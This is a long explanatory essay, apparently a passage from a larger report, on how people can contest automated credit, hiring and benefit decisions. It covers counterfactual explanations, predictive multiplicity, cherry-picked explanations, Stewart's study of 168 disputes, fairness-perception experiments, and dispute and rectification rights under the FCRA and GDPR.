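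All this assumes that the intuition is sound, but sometimes it isn't. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

The proof is convincing about reversals, but these methods could still support a review, which requires less evidence. If the intuition holds in the German case, the lender has decided wrongly on one of two nearly identical applications and cannot tell which without looking. That seems a good enough reason for a review. The case doesn't show how often banks' models behave like this, though. The researchers had let their model overfit, and it got 68% of test cases right on data in which about 70% of borrowers were good risks, so approving everyone would have worked slightly better.

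### What could overturn a refusal

The simplest ground for reversal is an incorrect feature value. If Leila proves that her limit was $8,000 and the lender runs the scorecard again, she gets 605 points and a loan. The lender could resist only by doubting its own scorecard. The error has to be large enough to matter, however. Had her true utilisation been 60%, the file would still have been wrong, but she would have lost the same 60 points. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to see the data behind the decision and to have what-if access, meaning that they can run a limited number of alternative inputs through the model. (Getting the credit bureau to correct its file is a separate legal procedure.)

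To illustrate predictive multiplicity, suppose instead that the 80% was accurate. Another scorecard that predicts repayment just as well might deduct only 45 points for high utilisation, which would leave Leila with exactly 600. Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models by the same process, and 30 of them approve her. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, 70 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

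Her argument has to be that the lender had no good reason to prefer a model that refused her to one that would have approved her. The disagreement among the models does not mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusal was correct, her lender used one of the 70 models that got it right. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) also says that such a conflict may give an applicant grounds to question the decision.

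It is unclear how many applicants could use this argument. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studies predictions of reoffending, concludes that multiplicity may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because many different models can still agree on most people. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes a conflict ratio for each individual, which a developer could use to flag doubtful cases where the models disagree.

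Neglected overruling evidence is a fact that the model has no field for. Suppose Leila's credit history is short because she has just moved to the US from a country where she repaid loans on time for ten years. The scorecard can be wrong about her even if it is right about people with her file in general. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that beliefs should be based on all the available evidence, and prove that an ideal model with more features makes no more mistakes on average than one with fewer.

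Their proof assumes that the lender has the additional facts about every applicant. If applicants submit the extra evidence themselves, they will mostly submit what helps them, so a lender has reason to discount it. The lender also has no set number of points to give for it. Leila needs 15 more points, and she would have to persuade someone that ten years of foreign repayments are worth at least that much. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this would often turn into a negotiation.

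Some argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all three kinds of evidence. The CJEU's ruling in CK's case clearly supports a person's right to access their own data. It is much less clear that a company must train more models to tell an applicant how many would have approved her.

### Errors that a counterfactual misses

Huang and Grote start from the ways in which a decision can go wrong and ask whether a counterfactual would expose each of them.

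An explanation of what would have changed the decision works best for showing direct discrimination, but only if it covers the right change. A model might reject a Black woman who would still have failed as a white woman or a Black man but would have succeeded as a white man. To rule out direct discrimination, someone has to test combinations of features as well as single ones, and five forbidden features give at least 31 changes to test. Models can also discriminate through proxies, such as a postcode in a segregated city. If a lender's model has no field for race, changing the applicant's race won't change the decision, even if postcode is a strong proxy for race.

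Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, scored badly on personality tests that employers used for low-skill service jobs. To contest a rejection, he would have had to show that a better test score would have got him an interview, that his condition explained the score, and that his condition did not affect how well he could do the work.

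A model can be accurate in general but rely on a pattern that does not hold for a particular person. In an invented case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. A counterfactual about his diet could help him contest the prediction, but only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern does not apply to him.

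Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find wrong input data. A counterfactual would reveal a faulty entry only if the lender happened to pick one that mentions it. Showing applicants their data and asking whether the entries are correct would be simpler and more reliable. Leila would have seen 80% next to her card and could have objected at once.

For the other errors, Huang and Grote propose that applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the field and the system. Stewart's proposal for testing rights is similar. With three questions, Leila might ask what would have happened with a limit of $8,000, with a different age, and with an address across town. Because she would choose the questions, the lender could not steer her towards a harmless answer. She might still waste them, but the case worker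 could help her choose useful ones. Huang and Grote present this as a pragmatic outline and leave open how much it should cost and who should pay.

### Explanations chosen to look acceptable

A lender that chooses which explanation to give can choose one that suits it. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender that tells Alice she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. Both explanations are true of the model, but the lender had said it prefers explanations with the fewest changes, so by its own rule it should have given her the one about gender. Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving an explanation that does not rank highest under the rule for choosing among explanations.

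The definition helps only if the lender fixes the rule beforehand. If it sees the candidate explanations first, it can usually find a respectable rule that favours the one it wants to give. Hinns and colleagues used a standard set of census records to test how well an auditor could detect this. Their simulated company secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming to choose those with the fewest changes. An auditor with the full code found nothing suspicious in the first 10 cases and 8 discrepancies in the first 100. When the company claimed instead to choose the closest counterfactual by distance, 10 cases were enough to expose it. An auditor without the random settings used to generate the explanations has a harder job, since chance alone can produce differences as large as those from cherry-picking.

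Alice has only her own case and no access to the code, so she could not detect the selection at all. Hinns and colleagues therefore put more faith in standard procedures that others can reproduce than in catching cheats afterwards.

A dishonest company can go further and design its model to hide bias from the explanation method. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) built biased models whose bias did not show up in LIME, SHAP or common counterfactual searches. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable because they test a model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person, so a model can discriminate against real applicants while showing no bias on the artificial ones.

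Newer work offers a partial defence. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats an attack of this kind and tests whether quality measures for explanations can detect it. One measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones, but the test covered only one known attack. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that such deception remains possible as long as an auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model. Slack and colleagues and Hinns and colleagues used public data sets, so they established what a dishonest company could do but not how many companies do it.

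### Gaming and copying

Companies can object that applicants who learn too much will game the system, but this is mainly an objection to advice about future applications. Huang and Grote take it seriously, and add that people who are already well off are better placed to game the system, which could widen existing inequalities. For example, Leila could lower her utilisation without repaying any debt by asking her card company for a higher limit. When she contests a past refusal, however, the facts are already fixed, and she is not gaming the system by proving what her limit was on the day she applied.

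The other objection is that outsiders could use explanations to copy the model. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, found attacks that used explanations to do this with fewer queries. Counterfactuals are especially revealing. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single exact counterfactual can be enough to recover a linear model, a type that banks often prefer because people can understand it. Such a model has a flat boundary between approval and refusal. If the lender measures distance in a straight line, the shortest change that leads to approval is at a right angle to that boundary, so its direction reveals the relative weight of every feature. With some other measures of distance, a copier needs one more counterfactual than the model has features,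 or 21 for a model with 20. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that models built from decision trees can also be copied efficiently.

Limiting each applicant to a few counterfactuals would therefore not always protect a simple model from being copied. But under Huang and Grote's proposal, applicants would suggest the change themselves, and the lender could answer with just yes or no. According to Otto and colleagues, earlier work found that such answers allow only an approximate copy of a linear model, and a good copy may take many carefully chosen queries.

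American notices usually list ranked reasons, which seem to add little risk of someone copying the model. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings of important features gave no systematic advantage to someone copying a model in the settings it tested, because access to the model's predictions was already enough. The copying objection is therefore strongest against exact counterfactuals that the lender generates. It doesn't justify withholding the 80% figure from Leila, since that figure is her own data and doesn't show how the model weighs it.

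## The argument that explanation alone does not help, and the replies

A lender could show Leila the 80% figure, explain its scorecard honestly, and still decline to look at her application again. Several legal scholars argue that an explanation on its own therefore does little for someone who wants a decision changed. The argument has four steps:

1. The decision-maker selects the reasons. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) groups counterfactuals with the reasons in US credit notices, because both highlight a few features of the model and leave out the rest.
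2. The applicant cannot check those reasons without evidence. Stewart gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but has no way to verify it or to compare herself with similar people.
3. Nobody has to act on her objection. Pi and Lee (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 real disputes and found that organisations often resist or sidestep demands for accountability.
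4. The explanation may persuade her to accept a wrong decision, as Metikoš feared after CK's case.

If the last step is right, an explanation could be worse than none, because an applicant who hears nothing at least stays suspicious. The rest of the argument shows only that explanations are not enough.

The argument took shape in 2017, the year before the GDPR took effect. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy". They feared that people who already give meaningless consent online would get meaningless transparency as well. They also pointed out that transparency rights in finance and credit had not reliably led to justice or effective remedies. Their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2017), called the fallacy "an illusion of remedy".

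Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that even when an explanation accurately describes the rule a model follows, people still have to judge whether the rule is defensible, and they usually do so by intuition. Intuition is a poor guide because machine learning is often useful for finding patterns that defy it. Selbst and Barocas therefore want explanations of how the developer built the model. Yurrita (2023) takes up this idea in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* and argues that most studies treat explanations as an end instead of a means of contesting decisions. Kaminski and Urban, who want a right to contest alongside system-wide rules, looked for templates in procedures that private companies already run, such as the US procedure for disputing credit card charges.

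### Stewart's 168 cases

The six steps from refusal to remedy are based on Stewart's five types of failure: opacity (no reasons at all), explanation without evidence, evidence without forum, forum without standards, and standards without remedies. A duty to explain a decision addresses only opacity.

Stewart collected 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025, most of them American, to test how much evidence matters. They cover employment, credit and insurance, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. Stewart reviewed about 800 results from two legal databases, then added enforcement actions by US agencies and cases from academic surveys, journalism and campaign groups. A case qualified if an algorithm played a material part in a harmful decision, someone challenged the decision through formal channels, and records showed the outcome or enough of the history.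 At least one entry, Amazon's abandonment of a hiring tool in 2018 after an internal audit, does not meet these criteria.

Stewart then graded how much evidence the challengers had. Full access meant the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant outputs or visible patterns only. A challenge succeeded if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment, an injunction or a regulator's formal finding. Leaving out 48 open cases, the results were:

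| Evidence access | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Challengers with some access therefore won 101 of 109 cases, and those without it won 1 of 11. The one win without access was in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from a benefits system in 2021 after public outcry and pressure from legislators.

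Stewart also graded the explanations by how detailed they were. Among challengers with access, 94% succeeded with a detailed explanation, 92% with a vaguer one and 94% with none. Four challengers without access had received detailed explanations. All of them lost, and their cases are the only direct evidence that a good explanation fails on its own.

Stewart describes the pattern as two gates. At the procedural gate, a challenger must get evidence. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court had sentenced with the help of a risk score, lost his challenge in 2016 without learning how the software weighted its inputs. At the doctrinal gate, the law must recognise the claim. The six claims that failed despite full access were all against online platforms, and Stewart attributes their failure to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

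The platform cases show that a claim can fail on the law alone, but they are doubtful examples of plaintiffs having full access. The two best known, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, ended before the plaintiffs had obtained the companies' documents, and the Supreme Court decided *Taamneh* under an anti-terrorism statute.

### Why the gap does not show cause

Stewart lists several other possible causes of the gap and does not claim that access caused it. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove. Plaintiffs may drop a case when the documents reveal no wrongdoing, so the case is never counted as a defeat. Companies may settle to avoid damaging disclosures, whatever the merits of the case. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong. Government agencies, which can often demand documents and choose which cases to bring, had access in all 34 of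 their resolved cases.

The coding adds to the problem, because Stewart decided borderline cases by how specific the claims were. A challenger who could make a testable claim, such as that the system penalises applicants over 50, counted as having partial access, while one who could say only that it was biased counted as having none. But a specific claim is usually also a better claim, so the measure of access partly measures the strength of the case. Stewart, working alone, graded every case, then regraded 50 of them two weeks later and gave 47 the same grade for access. This shows that Stewart was consistent, but not that a second researcher would have agreed.

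The group without access is also too small to support strong conclusions, and other tables in the study count 13 resolved cases in it instead of 11. Stewart cites defeats in cases about Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn to show that access is not always enough, yet the case list records no access in any of the three. Three more defeats came from arbitration clauses in disputes with Uber and Lyft, and two were complaints on which the Federal Trade Commission took no action. These challengers lacked a forum, and better evidence would not have given them one, because it would not have removed the arbitration clauses and the commission can decline even a well-documented complaint.

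Stewart's case for access therefore rests on fairness. A claim should fail because the evidence is against it, not because the claimant could not get any. This argument would hold even if access had never changed an outcome, but a legislature cannot use it to estimate how many wrong decisions a new right would correct.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes a right that applicants could use without going to court. An applicant would have 30 days to ask for a test version of the system if software played a material part in a decision against her. She could submit up to 50 altered applications and see the score, its confidence interval and her percentile rank for each, but not the model. The organisation would have to run these tests on the version of the system that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the applicant.

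In Stewart's example, Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, scores 0.42 on a hiring screen that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. She can appeal because a change that should not matter turned a rejection into a pass. Other grounds for appeal would be a shift of more than 15 percentile points, a smaller shift near the cut-off, or at least three tests that fit a known pattern of discrimination. The employer would then have to justify the difference but would not automatically have to reverse its decision.

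People will disagree about which changes should not matter. Maria's score also rises, to 0.64, when she replaces 25 years of "enterprise" experience with "extensive full-stack" experience. The employer could reasonably reply that these are different kinds of experience. Stewart leaves such disputes to the person who decides the appeal.

A company might also fear that applicants would copy its model. Stewart answers that 50 queries would explore less than 1% of the possibilities in a typical system. This is somewhat reassuring for a complicated model, but applicants could work out a simple linear model from exact scores in far fewer than 50 queries. The company could return only a pass or a fail instead, but then Maria could not show a shift in percentile.

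Companies could also cheat by making the system behave well when it detects a test, as some carmakers did in emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests and require companies to log any difference between how the system processes tests and how it processes normal cases.

A harder problem is that applicants with time and expert help would benefit most. Stewart wants a standard set of tests that runs automatically on request and produces a report in plain language, with publicly funded help for difficult cases. Fair housing testing in the US, which dates from 1968, is a precedent. But trained testers do that work, so the precedent better supports giving the right to organisations than leaving Maria to design her own experiments.

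### Whether explanations make people accept decisions

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three decisions in which public authorities refused a refugee's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate's application for a master's programme. Some participants saw only the refusal. Others also saw an empty reason (that the authority had followed the applicable regulations), a general rule, or the rule with a specific reason in causal or counterfactual form. About half saw notices signed by an official, and the rest saw notices stating that the decision was fully automated.

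Participants rated each decision's fairness from 1 to 7. Compared with giving no reason, the ratings rose as follows:

| Reason given | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Specific, causal | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| Specific, counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |

The sentence that gave no information had about a quarter of the effect of a causal reason in automated decisions, and almost half in human decisions. This supports the worry that a letter can seem fair without telling the reader anything. Specific reasons had a much larger effect, but participants could not tell whether those reasons were true, and they were judging refusals of other people.

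Earlier studies of empty reasons had conflicting results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study in which they raised trust only when people thought a human had written them, and another in which they made human moderators, but not AI ones, seem less biased. A third found that they strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations and appeals together. Its 267 participants read about a bank that refuses a customer a loan for a holiday or a home. Explanations improved ratings of the information the customer received, and a right to contest the decision improved ratings of the procedure. Human oversight of the original decision had no detectable effect on either rating. There was no sign that explanations made the right to contest matter less to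 participants, which counts against the idea that a good explanation satisfies people's wish for an appeal.

The right to contest did not satisfy participants either. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 when Kim could not contest the decision, and at −0.81 or −0.65 when Kim could, depending on what Kim was allowed to contest.

The wording of an explanation may matter less than these results suggest. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which the style of explanation affected perceived justice mainly when the same people saw several styles, whereas a rejected applicant normally gets one letter.

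Few experiments test how people react to systems that are wrong. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants accepted a deliberately less accurate AI more readily if they could interpret or challenge its reasoning, although the sample was moderate in size and trust was self-reported. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports two studies of predictive policing software. Explanations did not make participants' trust better match whether the system deserved it, and in the first study one type of explanation raised trust without improving that match. However, these participants were working with the software and were not subject to its decisions.

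Together, the experiments make it plausible that explanations soothe people. But none of them measured how many people contested a real refusal, so they don't show whether explanations reduce complaints.

### What reasons are good for

A duty to give reasons can help applicants even before they read the reasons. In US lending, it bars lenders from using a model if they cannot identify the reasons for its decisions, which protects even applicants who would never complain. The duty weakens if lenders go unpunished for giving plausible reasons that they never checked against the model.

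The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. As Huang and Grote describe it, this includes both contesting past decisions and navigating society's rules to reach one's goals. They also report Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's related view that people can plan their lives only if institutions are regular and understandable enough. On these views, Leila would gain something by learning that utilisation counts against her, even if her refusal stands.

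*The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* disputes this, arguing that the prevailing explanations of AI cannot guide planning, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or justify blaming anyone, because they are produced after the decision. LIME and SHAP fail to list features that would help applicants, which fits this criticism. The criticism applies much less to Leila's scorecard, where the points deducted are the actual reasons.

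Reasons can also give a lawyer somewhere to start. BEUC calls an explanation the minimum that consumers need to detect mistakes and seek redress. Stewart's coding of cases supports this more than Stewart's argument does. Stewart counts the factors in a US adverse action notice as partial access to evidence, and challengers with partial access won 56 of 58 cases. By that standard, Ruth's letter is evidence, because it gives her score and names the bureau whose report she can check. A sentence about applicable regulations would have given her nothing to investigate.

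People who face automated decisions seem to want other help as well as explanations. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), participants asked for cooperation in making sense of decisions, support in contesting them, and a clear account of who is responsible.

### Faults that one applicant cannot fix

Edwards and Veale also doubt that individual rights are the right tool. Software often does harm through the way it classifies groups, while data protection law gives its remedies to individuals. If Ruth's card company failed to report the limits of a million customers, a win for Ruth would correct only her own file, and most of the other customers might never discover the problem. Edwards and Veale would put more effort into building better systems, letting regulators and civil society groups review each system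 as a whole, and using the GDPR's impact assessments and certification schemes.

According to Huang and Grote, a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself, whereas developers and deployers have to show that a model is reliable overall. Relying on contestation alone therefore puts the work of finding errors on the people with the least information.

System-wide review has the opposite weakness. Stewart points out that an audit finding of a 3% disparate impact does not show whether a particular applicant's rejection was wrong. For this reason, Kaminski and Urban's combination makes sense. A regulator can require the card company to report its limits, but Ruth still needs a way to reopen her own refusal.

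### A stricter standard for software than for people

Other critics, according to Huang and Grote, object that the right to an explanation already demands more transparency than service industries, public policy or even science normally provides, and so holds software to a stricter standard than human decision-makers. Human officials can also write reasons afterwards to discourage appeals, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes, and courts cannot easily see how an official really reasoned. Henning and Langenbach's results fit this objection, since empty reasons made human decisions seem fairer too.

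Stewart gives three reasons for treating software differently from people. It repeats the same decision across thousands of cases, nobody can cross-examine it, and anyone with access can test it exactly by changing one input. The third is the most persuasive, because a loan officer who has already seen Maria's application cannot judge it afresh with a different graduation year. But it justifies a special right to test software, not a lower standard for people. Owen needs someone with a duty to look again just as much when a recruiter overlooks his forklift licence as when a parser does.

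## Correcting wrong data in credit reports and background checks

The FCRA, the US law on consumer reports, gives Ruth the right to dispute errors in her credit report. She has this right against the credit bureau, not the bank that refused her.

### Ruth's dispute, step by step

Ruth orders her free report and sees that her card's limit is missing. She can dispute the entry even though nothing in it is false, because the part of the FCRA that governs disputes (*Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* in the U.S. Code) covers incomplete as well as inaccurate information.

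Filing a dispute is free. Ruth writes to the bureau that her limit is $5,000 and encloses a card statement showing it. The CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises people to contact the company that supplied the data as well. She shouldn't contact only the card company, because the FCRA generally lets consumers sue a supplier over a failed investigation only if a bureau forwarded the dispute to it.

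Suppose the bureau receives her letter on March 16. It has 30 days to investigate, and up to 15 more if she sends further relevant information during that time. It can stop early if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous or that she hasn't provided enough information to investigate, but it must tell her why and what is missing. Otherwise, it has five business days to notify the card company and pass on all the relevant information she sent.

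The card company must then investigate too, review what the bureau sent, and report its findings. If the entry was wrong or incomplete, the company must also notify every other nationwide bureau it gave the same data to. The bureau must correct or delete anything found to be inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable.

Deletion helps when a file contains someone else's debt, but it can hurt people who need the deleted record. ProPublica (2026) interviewed Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran whose ten-year mortgage history had disappeared from his reports by mistake. The bureaus refused to restore it, and lenders told him he did not have enough years of credit to refinance his home or car.

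The bureau must send Ruth the result and a revised report within five business days of finishing its investigation. She should hear by late April, or by early May if the bureau used the extension, about two months after the refusal. If she still disagrees, she can ask how the bureau checked the entry and add a short statement to her file. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it.

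If Ruth asks, the bureau must also report a deletion or a dispute statement to anyone she names who received the old information in the past six months (two years for employers). This provision doesn't mention other corrections, such as adding a missing credit limit, so she should send the revised report to the bank herself, though the bank may ignore it.

### How a dispute becomes a code

Bureaus send most disputes to suppliers through an online platform called e-OSCAR. The CFPB's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), which opened a lawsuit against Experian, describes the message as a one-page form that identifies the consumer, shows the disputed account as it currently appears, and gives the reason for the dispute as a three-digit code. The form sometimes includes a short written description, and the bureau can attach the consumer's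 documents. The supplier returns the form with a two-digit code indicating whether the information is accurate or needs to be changed or deleted. The two companies typically have no other contact about the dispute.

One of the codes means that the consumer disputes the information as inaccurate but gives no specifics. If a clerk at the bureau chose that code for Ruth and left out her card statement, the card company would learn only that she objected to something about the account. It might check the balance, find that $1,800 was right, and confirm the entry. Ruth would then get a letter saying the card company had verified the information, although nobody had checked her limit.

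The CFPB alleged that Experian routinely made mistakes of this kind, such as using the generic code for people who had given specifics and a code for closed accounts for people who said they had paid. Its website had no option for a debt settled for less than the full amount, though e-OSCAR has a code for this. Staff sometimes failed to attach documents, against Experian's own policy. According to the CFPB, Experian also accepted suppliers' answers when the consumer had sent strong evidence against them, such as a settlement agreement or the case number of a bankruptcy that had wiped out the debt.

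Experian denies the allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true. In May 2025 a judge ruled that the CFPB had sufficiently alleged that Experian sent suppliers incomplete dispute records, as Bloomberg Law's *Experian Must Face Biden-Era Suit Over Consumer Data Disputes* (2025) reports. The CFPB filed a revised complaint that August. In summarizing it on its case page, the bureau emphasizes Experian's reliance on suppliers and its reinsertion of deleted entries, but does not mention the codes.

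Long before the lawsuit, the National Consumer Law Center's *Automated Injustice* (2009) accused all three large bureaus of reducing detailed letters to two- or three-digit codes and failing to forward the documents. Codes are hard to avoid when Experian alone typically processes more than a million disputes a month. But the form has room for attachments, so a bureau can use codes and still forward the evidence.

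Staffing may explain part of the problem. ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 workers handling disputes over 38 million entries in 2021, or about 222,000 entries per worker. TransUnion says it has since hired more but won't say how many.

### Suing over a failed investigation

Under the FCRA, Ruth can sue the bureau if it did not investigate reasonably, and the card company if it failed to investigate after the bureau notified it. If either was negligent, she can recover her actual losses. Suppose she borrowed $20,000 elsewhere for five years at 10% interest instead of 7%. She would pay about $1,700 more in interest, which is far less than a lawsuit costs. The law therefore makes a losing defendant pay the consumer's reasonable legal fees. For willful violations, a court can award $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss, plus punitive damages. She must sue within two years of discovering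 the violation and within five years of when it happened.

Ruth cannot win just by showing that the bureau reached the wrong answer, because it may have investigated reasonably and still missed the error. Some federal appeals courts also limit these claims to errors that a bureau can verify objectively, which makes it harder to sue when the disagreement is over who legally owes a debt.

Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, tried nearly everything else before suing the three credit bureaus. Her reports listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, and her score fell by about 85 points. ProPublica reports that she disputed the debt twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, without addressing her documents. She tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager confirming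 that she did not owe the money. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the correspondence came from her. She sued in January 2026, after nearly a year in which no one would apply the legal standard to her evidence.

### The extra step for jobs

Unlike a lender, an employer must give the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before rejecting them because of a background check. Suppose Owen receives a provisional offer from another company, but the background check lists a conviction that belongs to a different man with the same name. Because Owen has a copy of the report, he can point out the different date of birth before the company makes its final decision.

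A correction can still come too late. The FCRA doesn't say how long the employer must wait after sending the copy, and many employers wait about five business days. The reporting agency has 30 days to investigate. It may delete an obvious mistake within days, but if it takes the full 30, the employer can hire someone else without breaking this rule. Owen can have the agency tell the employer about the deletion, but the employer doesn't have to reopen the job. He may be able to sue the agency for damages if it failed to use reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy.

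The advance copy also helps only applicants who reach a background check. Software ranked Owen 57th before any background check, so there was no report to send him, unless the ranking itself counts as a report.

### How common errors are

The main US study of credit-report errors is old, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published it in February 2013. In the study, 1,001 people checked 2,968 of their own credit reports with help from a researcher. They disputed possible errors, and FICO recalculated their scores after any corrections.

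In the FTC's study, one in four people found an error that might affect their score, and one in five had an error corrected on at least one report. About one in ten saw their score change. One in twenty people had a change of more than 25 points on at least one report, and one in 250 had a change of more than 100 points. The FTC concluded that 5% of consumers had errors that could make them pay more for products such as car loans and insurance. If the rate were the same today, about 10 million of the more than 200 million Americans with credit files would have such errors.

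Four out of five study participants who filed disputes got some change to their report. Someone disputing alone might do worse, since the participants had help identifying and correcting their errors.

### How often complaints bring relief

The CFPB received 5.8 million complaints about credit reports and other consumer reports in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), and sent 5.3 million of them to companies for a response. The companies closed 40% of these with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected report, 51% with only an explanation, and 0.02% with a payment. Most of the rest got an administrative response, which a company can use if, for example, it suspects fraud or thinks an unauthorised third party sent the complaint.

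The average combines very different rates across bureaus. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax's rate did not fall similarly. Equifax had agreed to a CFPB order to reform its dispute process days before the change of administration in January 2025. After the change, the agency froze investigations and dropped several enforcement actions.

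This timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that bureaus correct more when they fear a regulator. The order did not specifically cover complaints sent through the CFPB, and TransUnion attributes its decline to a change in how it handles complaints from third parties. The bureaus blame much of the volume on credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones.

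The CFPB gave a more favourable account in June 2026, noting that the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Both accounts can be true, because the number of complaints roughly doubled and Equifax and TransUnion provided almost all the relief. The CFPB also acknowledged that companies had defined relief differently, and has issued a new manual to standardise the definitions.

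Older figures show how much the definition of relief matters. According to an earlier CFPB analysis, the three bureaus together reported relief in nearly 25% of complaints about disputed errors in 2019 and in less than 2% in 2021. For 2022, TransUnion reported relief in most complaints and Equifax in none, yet the CFPB (2023) judged from Equifax's letters that Equifax had corrected about as much as the other bureaus.

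None of these figures measures how often justified disputes succeed. Some complaints challenge accurate entries, one person can file several, and the bureaus don't publish the results of disputes sent to them directly. Direct disputes are becoming more important because the CFPB now tells people to file one before they complain to the agency. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) objects that the law creating the CFPB contains no such requirement.

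People and bureaus also disagree about who contacted the bureau before complaining to the CFPB. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) shows that about 90% of people who complained about errors or failed investigations said they had already contacted the bureau. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this for about 37% of them and TransUnion for about 30%.

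### Rectification in Europe

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed. The UK's version contains the same right. In both, the right applies to almost any organisation that holds the data, not just reporting agencies. If a European employer's parser missed the forklift licence on Owen's CV, he could ask the employer to correct its record.

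The organisation normally has a month to respond, and can take two more for complex requests. While it checks the disputed data, the person can demand that it restrict its use of them, whereas a US bureau can keep reporting a disputed entry during its investigation. The European organisation must also pass a correction on to everyone who received the data, without being asked, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A corrected record does not by itself reverse a European decision either.

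### True facts and a wrong prediction

Correction works best on facts that someone can check, such as a credit limit or a conviction. A score is harder to correct because it is the result of a calculation. If Ruth's missing limit lowered her score, she can have the limit added, and her next score will use it. But the FCRA's dispute procedure covers information in her file, so she can't use it to argue that 664 is too low for someone with her record. Colorado's new rules also exclude scores from correction.

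European law is less clear. In joint guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that the right to rectification covers scores and profiles as well as the data behind them. But they gave the example of a patient whom software puts in a high-risk group for heart disease. Even if he never falls ill, the profile isn't necessarily inaccurate, because it stated only a probability. He can add a statement of his own, but he can't insist on being moved to a lower-risk group.

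The CJEU reasoned similarly in *Nowak* (2017), where it held that a candidate's exam answers are personal data. He could have them rectified if the examiners had mixed up his script with someone else's, but not because they were wrong, since wrong answers accurately record what he knew on the day. By analogy, Ruth could correct a score that belonged to another customer or that the bureau had miscalculated, but probably not one that the model calculated as designed.

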